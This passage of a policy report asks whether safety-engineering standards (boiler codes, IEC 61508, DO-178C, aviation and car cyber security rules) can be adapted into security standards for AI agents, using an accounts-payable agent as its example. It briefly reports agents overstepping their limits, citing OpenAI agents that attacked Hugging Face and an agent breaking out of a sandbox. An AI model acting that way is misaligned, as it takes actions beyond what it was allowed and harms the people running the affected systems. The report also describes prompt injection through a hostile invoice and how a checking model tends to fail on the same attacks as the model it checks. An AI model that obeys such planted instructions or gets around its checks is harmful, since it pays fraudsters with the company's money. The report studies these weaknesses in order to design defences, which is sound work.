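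In March 1905, a boiler explosion flattened a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME's *Engineering History* explains that the disaster prompted the state to set up a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908. As other states wrote their own rules, manufacturers faced having to build the same boiler differently for each state. In 1911, ASME's president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a single code. ASME gave the work to volunteers from manufacturers, users and government agencies, under a chairman who had served on the Massachusetts board. The first edition, 114 pages long, came out in 1915.

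Most US states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law. In 1919, state inspectors founded a national board to qualify inspectors to a common standard. Many boiler inspectors today work for insurers. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, but better steel and the switch from steam engines to electric motors also helped, so the code's contribution is unknown. Some manufacturers had fought regulation, while others preferred one strict code to many conflicting ones. AI developers who face different laws in Illinois, New York and California may come to prefer a single standard for the same reason.

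The early code also required a boiler's calculated bursting pressure to be about five times its working pressure. Such a margin works because strength is continuous, so a shell that holds at a high pressure will also hold at a lower one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software usually has no equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive stress. Likewise, an agent that resists a thousand elaborate attacks may still obey a plain request in an ordinary-looking invoice.

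### Integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, which dates from the late 1990s and had a major revision in 2010, covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe. A typical system uses a sensor and valve to stop the flow into a tank when the pressure rises too high. Engineers estimate how often the hazard would cause harm without the system and decide what rate they can tolerate. The gap between the two rates determines the safety integrity level (SIL) that the protective function needs.

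| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for a function needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose the finance company expects one serious attempt a year to divert $200,000, and will accept an average loss of $400 a year. Its protections can then fail in at most one attempt in 500, which falls within SIL 2. To do this calculation, the company has to state how much loss it will accept, which it could avoid doing if the requirement were only for "adequate security".

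The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, also publishes failure rates for human operators. In a well-designed system, an operator typically fails to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the rate may fall to one in a hundred. On those figures, a clerk's approval would rarely justify a claim above SIL 1, so the company in this example could not rely on it alone.

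The failure rates in the table work well for parts that wear out, because engineers can measure how long valves and sensors last. Software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same design mistakes from the day it ships. IEC 61508 therefore asks for stricter software development methods at higher levels. A "SIL 3" label on software describes how engineers built it, and they may never have measured how often it fails. Ladkin (2008) notes that HSE nevertheless uses the standard to judge whether a company has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

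### Assurance levels in aviation software

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, but it does not assign failure rates to software. RTCA, a US non-profit, published the standard in 2011, and regulators accept it as a way to show compliance with their rules.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need independence |
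|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Independence means that somebody other than the author checks the work. Traceability means that engineers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and can trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. For the payment gate, the clause on approved accounts would lead to one comparison in the code and to a test with an unlisted account. Working backwards from the code might reveal an "emergency override" that a programmer had added even though no clause required it.

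At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the gate, seven well-chosen tests satisfy this rule, while covering every combination of facts would take 64. Following the rule in a large program is very expensive, and researchers have questioned whether it catches enough mistakes to justify the cost.

Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage do not work for a language model. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and engineers cannot match any of them to a requirement. Nearly every input runs through the same arithmetic, so a test that exercises all of the code gives no evidence about which inputs, such as a malicious invoice, would deceive the model.

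### What testing cannot establish

Aviation rules commonly limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this target. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing, or more than 340,000 years for one unit running continuously.

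Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing many copies of a system at once doesn't solve this problem. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before one failed. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve it either, because the remaining faults are the ones that rarely cause failures. In one experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six corrections. If that trend continued, the last fault the engineers had to remove would take about 340,000 years to appear.

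Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which combine evidence with prior belief. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for a thousand hours without failing should give it only even odds of lasting another thousand. A developer's record also supports only modest claims. If all n of its past products have met their target, the estimated chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next product falls short is still one in twelve.

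IEC 61508 has not fully resolved this difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

The accounts-payable agent has an easier target than an aircraft. If the company can accept one wrong decision by the gate in 100,000 requests, about 300,000 tests without an error would support that rate. At a tenth of a second each, they would take a little over eight hours. Butler and Finelli accept that fast tests can work for a system that receives inputs slowly, but Littlewood and Strigini require the test inputs to be statistically representative of real use. Tests can represent ordinary invoices this way, but not hostile ones, because the attacker chooses them.

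### When two protections fail together

If one protection is not reliable enough, engineers usually add another. Two layers that each fail 1% of the time would both fail only 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent. In practice, layers often fail together because of something they share, which is known as a common-cause failure.

IEC 61508 accounts for this with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each layer fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is about βp + ((1 − β)p)². When p is 1% and β is 10%, shared causes contribute 0.1% and independent failures about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, so about 11 in 10,000 hostile invoices would get past both layers, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the layers failed independently.

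The standard estimates β with a checklist of about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. For sensors and valves, the checklist gives values between 1% and 10%. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) compared such estimates with about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It proposed values of 11% to 20%, whereas the industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%.

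Their estimates are uncertain too. Among level sensors, 13 of 54 dangerous failures belonged to three shared events, and three formulas gave estimates of 13%, 18% and 24% from those numbers. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) argues that the checklist often overstates β and leads to unnecessary safety features. It also finds that most shared failures in railway data came from operations, while the standard concentrates on design. The two studies disagree about the direction of the error, but both give reasons to distrust a generic checklist and to collect field data.

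Using different designs reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of invoices are so confusing that each of two checkers misjudges half of them, and neither ever misjudges the rest. Each checker then fails on 0.5% of invoices, and both fail on 0.25%. That is 100 times the rate for independent failures, even though neither checker influences the other.

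Correlated errors are a serious problem when one model checks another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this.

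Those results concern forecasts and test questions, so they do not supply a β for hostile invoices. Gray Swan's competition provides closer evidence. Of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% also worked on each of the other models. If a checking model were equally vulnerable to attacks that beat the first model, and the first model failed 1% of the time, both would fail 0.44% to 0.81% of the time. The checker would then stop only 19% to 56% of the attacks that got past the first model. A real checker might do better because its job is different and its instructions can be too, but it still reads the attacker's text. One contribution to ITU's workshop report goes further and holds that agents cannot be trusted to review their own or other agents' output.

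The payment gate is a much better second layer because it does not read the email. But it is not fully independent either. If a clerk copies a fraudster's account from an email into the supplier register, the account will match the register when the model checks it and count as approved at the gate. A standard could require developers to list what each pair of protections shares, including data and staff, before they claim any benefit from having two.

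### Attackers and open-ended tasks

The comparison with valves and sensors weakens when failures are deliberate. Two worn valves fail on the same day by chance, but an attacker can keep revising an invoice until it defeats both models. β has no stable value against an attacker with enough attempts, because the attacker is searching for cases in which the layers fail together. Calculations with β are still useful for accidents and can show that a design is weak, but they cannot show that it would withstand an attack.

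Many safety systems also depend on a safe state they can enter when something may be wrong. A chemical plant can shut down, and the gate can refuse a payment. But an attacker may want to cause that shutdown or refusal, so a security standard has to require a manual way to pay as well as an automatic refusal.

Open-ended tasks cause a different difficulty because DO-178C starts from written requirements. Engineers can write requirements for "refuse any account missing from the register", but not for "answer suppliers' questions sensibly", since nobody can list the right answer to every question in advance. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that no system can be dependable in all respects, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. For an agent, that means making separate claims about a few forbidden outcomes and evaluating the quality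 of its ordinary work in other ways.

### How aircraft and car standards added security

Safety engineers have already had to adapt their methods to account for attackers. In 2014, RTCA published DO-326A, which adds a security process alongside the usual safety assessment of an aircraft. The manufacturer identifies what an attacker could reach, works out how an attack could affect the flight, and shows that its protections reduce the risk enough. Europe's aviation regulator has required security assessments for new designs since 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set security conditions for individual aircraft models for years before it proposed general rules in 2024.

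The car industry followed after two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet in 2015, which led the manufacturer to recall 1.4 million vehicles. The industry's existing safety standard, ISO 26262, grades a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could keep control. But an attacker can wait for the dangerous situation or create it. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, therefore has engineers rate how feasible an attack is. One method it describes scores the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that the attacker would need.

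The accounts-payable agent would do badly on this scale because writing a hostile invoice takes little time and no special equipment, and anyone can email the accounts mailbox. The company can rate the attack without guessing how many fraudsters will try it, which it has no data on. The rating can go out of date when somebody publishes a working attack, so ISO/SAE 21434 calls for manufacturers to keep watching for new threats after they sell the car.

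A United Nations regulation gives these practices legal force. In the EU, it has applied to new car models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must show an authority that they manage cyber security throughout a vehicle's life. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because the car did not meet the rules.

### How current standards treat learned components

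Older safety standards mostly avoid machine learning. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Newer texts explain how to use machine learning within limits. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives car makers guidance on requirements for training data and models, and on monitoring them after release. The European aviation regulator's guidance covers models that stop learning before they enter service. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, but it is uncertain whether they had published it by December 2026.

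A model that stops changing can keep its certificate as long as the rest of the system stays the same. Agents rarely meet that condition because their memories and hosted models change often.

Another approach from aviation suits agents better. ASTM International, a US standards organisation, has published a practice called run-time assurance, in which engineers pair a complex flight function that they cannot verify with a simpler monitor that they can. The monitor switches to a safe fallback whenever the aircraft approaches a set limit. The payment gate works the same way, with refusal as the fallback.

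### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so more rigorous testing against those requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

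The second layer, the pilots, was not independent of the first. The same faulty sensor also set off several misleading warnings, which distracted the crew while they tried to work out what was happening. Similarly, an employee who approves payments based on the agent's own summary is not independent of the agent.

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work because it has too few engineers to check everything and those employees know the designs best. In 2020, a US House committee reported on how this arrangement had failed. Boeing had given MCAS much more power over the aircraft late in development, and key FAA officials did not know. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Congress then restricted delegation. Before delegating work on new and unusual critical features, the FAA must now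 check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

A scheme for agents will probably have to delegate too, because there are few qualified testers. A vendor's engineers could run routine tests, but the scheme's operator should judge how much harm the agent could do. Otherwise a vendor could describe a new payment tool as a minor update.

### Which practices transfer

Practices from safety engineering transfer well where they apply to ordinary software or to how people and companies behave, but badly where they assume that failures are accidental or that someone can write a complete specification.

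| Practice | Use for agent systems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal adoption, with inspectors and insurers | Transfers | It needs only requirements that an inspector can check |
| Grading by the harm a failure could cause | Transfers | The harm depends on what the agent can reach, which an assessor can list |
| Numerical failure rates | Transfer for accidental errors in the gate, not for attacks on the model | The attacker chooses the inputs |
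| Traceability from requirement to code and test | Transfers for the gate, credentials and filters | Engineers cannot match a model's learned numbers to requirements |
| Independent checking | Transfers | It depends on who does the work, not on the technology |
| Beta factors | Transfer as a search for shared causes, not yet as numbers | Nobody has field data on agents' protections failing together |
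| Design margins | Do not transfer to the model | Resisting a hard attack does not imply resisting an easy one |
| Attack-feasibility ratings | Transfer, with regular updates | A published attack can make a difficult fraud easy |
| Certifying a fixed model | Transfers only in part | Memory, prompts and hosted models keep changing |
| A simple monitor around a complex function | Transfers where a safe fallback exists | The company can delay a payment, but other agents may have no harmless way to stop |
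| Delegated certification | Transfers if the authority classifies the hazard itself | A vendor gains from a low classification |

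## Can standards be established within a decade?

Judging by earlier standards, ten years should be enough to turn a short list of controls for agents into binding rules. It may not be enough for requirements on how well a model resists attack, because there is no agreed way to test resistance and models change much faster than committees can write standards.

### Drafting and revision times

ISO and the IEC limit how long drafting can take. Under their procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026), the chief executive's office cancels any project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, unless it grants a single extension of up to 12 months. The committee must review a first edition within five years, but if it confirms the text, the next review can wait another 12 years. The committee may revise the text sooner, but it could publish a standard for agents in 2027, confirm it in 2032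 and have no duty to review it again until 2044.

The IETF has become slower at publishing documents. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues calculated in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021) that the average document took 469 days from first draft to publication in 2001 and 1,170 days in 2020. Huitema found in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* that documents in a random sample took an average of three years and four months. They spent two years and ten months of that in working groups, so faster reviews and editing could have saved at most about six months.

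How long ETSI takes depends partly on the type of document. ETSI's *Standards making* explains that a technical specification needs only the approval of the committee that wrote it. A European Standard also needs a public enquiry and at least 71% of a weighted national vote. NIST's times vary even more, from about three months for the key practices to more than 12 years between editions of its incident guide.

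Publishing a standard rarely makes it binding, so the table shows the number of years from an early text to the first law, government rule or contract that required compliance.

| Precedent | Starting text | First binding use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler rules | ASME's testing code, 1884 | Massachusetts rules, 1908 | 24 |
| Orange Book | First edition, 1983 | US government requirement for C2, 1992 | 9 |
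| PCI DSS | First version, 2004 | Card companies' contracts, 2005 | About 1 |
| Aircraft cyber security | DO-326A, 2014 | European rules for new designs, 2021 | About 7 |
| Consumer devices | UK code, 2018 | UK law, 2024 | 5.5 |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, 2021 | First high-risk duties, due in December 2027 | Nearly 7 |

Four of the six fall between 5.5 and nine years. If a standards body agreed on requirements for agents in 2028, they would become binding between 2033 and 2037 at the same pace. PCI DSS was much faster because the card companies could enforce it through the banks they already dealt with.

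These precedents probably make the process look faster than it is, because many standards never become binding. Some laws adopt only part of a standard, as when the UK adopted only three subjects from the consumer device standard. The EU could also postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties again before the Act takes full effect. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, gives 2028 as the expected date for full effect.

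Standards that support a law can also take years. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a December bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the European Commission has cited the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, more than three years after requesting it. Providers of high-risk systems still have no cited standard for the Act's security requirement.

### How far AI could move in one drafting cycle

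METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In mid-2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times during a three-year drafting cycle, a 512-fold increase. If models could complete one-hour tasks when drafting began, they could complete tasks requiring about three months of full-time work by the time the standard was published.

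This extrapolation is very uncertain. METR's figures for 2019 to 2025 give a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, task length would increase 35-fold in three years, from an hour to roughly a working week. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the faster trend is continuing. Task length also does not directly measure how well an agent can break out of a sandbox or resist malicious instructions in an invoice.

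How well a standard holds up as agents become more capable depends on what each clause covers. The payment gate's decision does not depend on the agent's capability, so the rule could stay the same for ten years. Assessors would still need to search harder for ways around it, because a more capable agent might find a forgotten bank credential that an earlier one would have missed. A pass mark for a model's resistance to prompt injection, however, could be out of date before it is published.

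### How experts ranked standards

Not all experts see standards as the most urgent work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior specialists and then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be. The cost-effectiveness score combines a priority's importance, the effort it requires and the attention its area already receives.

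| Priority | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information and incident reports | 2 | 6 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 3 | Outside the top ten |
| Protocols for assessment and auditing | 7 | Outside the top ten |
| Risk management framework for agents | 10 | 4 |
| Specifications for top-tier attack testing | Outside the top ten | 2 |
| AI security standards | Outside the top ten | 7 |

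The experts apparently thought standards would achieve a lot for the effort involved but were less important than several other measures. However, some of those measures would be part of a standard. A permission framework would supply requirements for the accounts-payable agent, and a specification for attack testing would help two laboratories reach the same verdict. The ranking is therefore partly about the order in which to do the work.

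The study had only 14 participants, so a difference of one or two places in the ranking means little. It also focuses on frontier AI, and its top priority for importance, deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, has little to do with supplier payments.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells attack testing and security audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and hold shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias. Irregular could gain from more standards, so any bias would probably have raised the rank of standards. Standards still missed the top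 ten for importance, and that result is easier to trust than the high ranks of attack testing and permission frameworks, which could also benefit these companies.

### Objections and replies

Standardising too early can lock in a poor design. If a committee had required CaMeL in 2025, every vendor might have had to copy a system in which an untrusted account number could lose its label. The market can also lock in a poor design when there is no standard. Cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, came into wide use before the IETF had examined them. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* argues that the IETF's public review could have caught their privacy and security flaws first.

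The IETF also guarded against premature standards. *HTTP Cookies* explains that a specification could not advance past its first formal stage until at least two independently developed products worked together. Similarly, a standard for agents could make a control mandatory only after two vendors had built it separately and two laboratories had agreed on the test results. This would not guarantee adoption. In 1997, the IETF told browser makers to make their default settings block third-party cookies, which advertisers use to track people, but the makers of the leading browsers ignored the instruction.

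Large companies may capture the committees. McQuistin and colleagues found that Google and Huawei had gained influence at the IETF. Taking votes away from companies may not prevent this. EU rules leave decisions on the standards that the Commission requests to national bodies, but ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank, argues that multinationals, unlike small firms, can take part in every national body.

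Publishing minutes and reasons for decisions would help more, as would paying for buyers, small firms and independent researchers to attend. These measures would reduce the large companies' advantage but not eliminate it. The same companies would also have an advantage without a standard, because they would set the rules through their products.

Organisations can also pursue compliance instead of security. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, gave member states an average score of nearly 90 out of 100 for supply-chain practices. In a separate ENISA survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. The score covers national policy and practice while the survey covers individual organisations, so a good score may reveal little about a particular supplier. Standards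 writers can reduce this problem by requiring results that an assessor can test, such as refusing a payment to an unlisted account, though a company might still neglect whatever the standard leaves out.

National rules may diverge even when they start from the same law. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that Italy introduced criminal penalties in September 2026 for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems. But countries can attach different penalties to the same technical text, and a vendor would then need to build and test its payment gate only once. The UK has chosen this approach, and its technology department, DSIT, committed in the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to updating its code to match ETSI's version. A shared text works for payment gates and network filters because governments have little reason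 to disagree about them, but it will not settle disputes over political content or which countries' companies to trust.

The hardest objection to answer is that dangerous systems will arrive before the standards, because some already have. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any standards body had published requirements for containing them. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Because a standard due in 2033 cannot protect anyone in 2027, protection in the meantime has to come from developers' own limits, existing law, contracts and decisions not to deploy some agents. Standards would still be useful for the many ordinary agents that companies will keep installing, but they are a weak reason to release a dangerous system sooner.

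### Ways to go faster

A standards body can save years by adopting a text that others have already debated. ETSI (2025) announced the first version of its AI baseline 12 weeks after the UK published the code of practice it is based on. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) found the two indistinguishable at first glance, with identical principles and phases. A standards body could adopt NIST's overlay for agents in the same way once it is finished.

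Provisional specifications are another option. ISO and the IEC can issue a Publicly Available Specification when the market urgently needs one. It can contain requirements and needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. The committee must convert or withdraw it within six years, which limits the damage from a premature design. But ISO and the IEC permit competing specifications on the same subject, which could confuse buyers. CEN's *Technical Specifications (TS)* sets a default of 52 weeks to reach the final vote on a similar European document.

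The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also shortening their procedures. Their *Improving the EN Development Process* cuts the formal vote to four weeks from late 2026 and, from early 2027, lets committees skip it if the public enquiry succeeds and they make no technical changes. If their drafting groups take as large a share of the total time as the IETF's did, these changes will help only modestly.

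Replaceable annexes for test methods and attack lists could save more time, provided they are separate documents, because ISO/IEC rules treat even an amendment to a published standard as a new project. The payment gate's test requests, for example, could go in a provisional specification that experts can replace without reopening the main text.

Changes to open protocols can spread through software updates. McQuistin and colleagues found that IETF documents tended to succeed when they built on existing work and had well-defined requirements. For agents, this favours extending OAuth, which many products already support, over designing a new identity system.

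Standards committees could use incident reports to decide what to revise. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe incident or an actively exploited vulnerability, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Once a fix exists and the manufacturer agrees, the EU publishes the vulnerability in a database. In the United States, The Vanguard USA notes that the federal key practices include a request that developers voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.

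Those reports do not automatically lead to a revised standard, but a standard could include a trigger for review. For example, if an authority confirmed that an attack had defeated a required control at two organisations, the expert group would have 30 days to change the annex or explain publicly why it had not. This would work only if companies reported enough detail to reproduce the attack.

AI tools can help draft standards, but reaching agreement and ensuring quality usually take much longer than drafting. The Open Data Institute's *The standards lifecycle* gives the example of GTFS, a data format for public transport, whose first schema took about an hour to write. AI could also make it easier to follow a standard's development. *Automating IETF Insights generation with AI* (2024) describes a system that generates reports on working groups' activity, which might help small firms that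 cannot attend every meeting.

Testing could benefit more. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST launched a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on sequestered data, which developers cannot train on. Before finalising a clause, standards writers could also run automated attackers against several vendors' payment gates and have people check the results. ISO and IEC do not count time spent on tests between laboratories towards the drafting limit, so committees have little reason to skip them.

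### A conditional sequence to 2036

The sequence below is an analysis of what would have to happen, not a forecast. The dates allow time for each step to build on earlier ones, and some steps overlap.

| Step | What it depends on | What would show that it had stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and tests, 2027–2028 | NIST finishes its agent overlays, and vendors let laboratories compare results on the same systems | At the end of 2028, laboratories still disagree about whether the same payment gate passes |
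| Procurement baselines, 2028–2030 | Governments, banks and large companies put a few of the tested clauses into contracts | Contracts still ask only for "adequate security" or a management certificate |
| Accredited assessment, 2029–2032 | Buyers create enough paid work to train testers, and accreditors check them with hidden flaws | Long queues, laboratories that miss known flaws, or certificates for nearly every applicant |
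| Legal duties, 2032–2036 | Legislators choose provisions that assessors can already check, and can update the edition they cite | Repeated postponements, or a law that requires a control attackers have already defeated |

For the accounts-payable agent, the first step would produce an agreed version of clause A and its tests. The company's bank might then require a tested gate before issuing a payment credential. If many banks did the same, laboratories would have a reason to hire and train testers. A legislature could require the gate only after that, because otherwise long queues for testing would force it to postpone the requirement.

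Revision has to begin with the first step, because attacks will come before all the steps are complete. If the expert group takes two years to respond to the first attack that defeats a gate, the later steps will spread an outdated control.

The third step looks the most fragile because it depends on competent testers, who are already scarce. Standards bodies can borrow texts and buyers can copy contract terms, but there is no similar shortcut for supplying testers. If this step were delayed, legislators would have to choose between postponing the duties and accepting superficial assessments.

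A disaster could also change the order by prompting legislation before the standards are finished. The Brockton explosion led Massachusetts to write boiler rules before ASME had a national code, and a very large theft by an agent might have the same effect. Legislators would then have to use whatever texts existed. If the first step were complete, they could require a tested payment gate. Otherwise, they might have to choose between a vague duty to be secure and a ban on agents that make payments.
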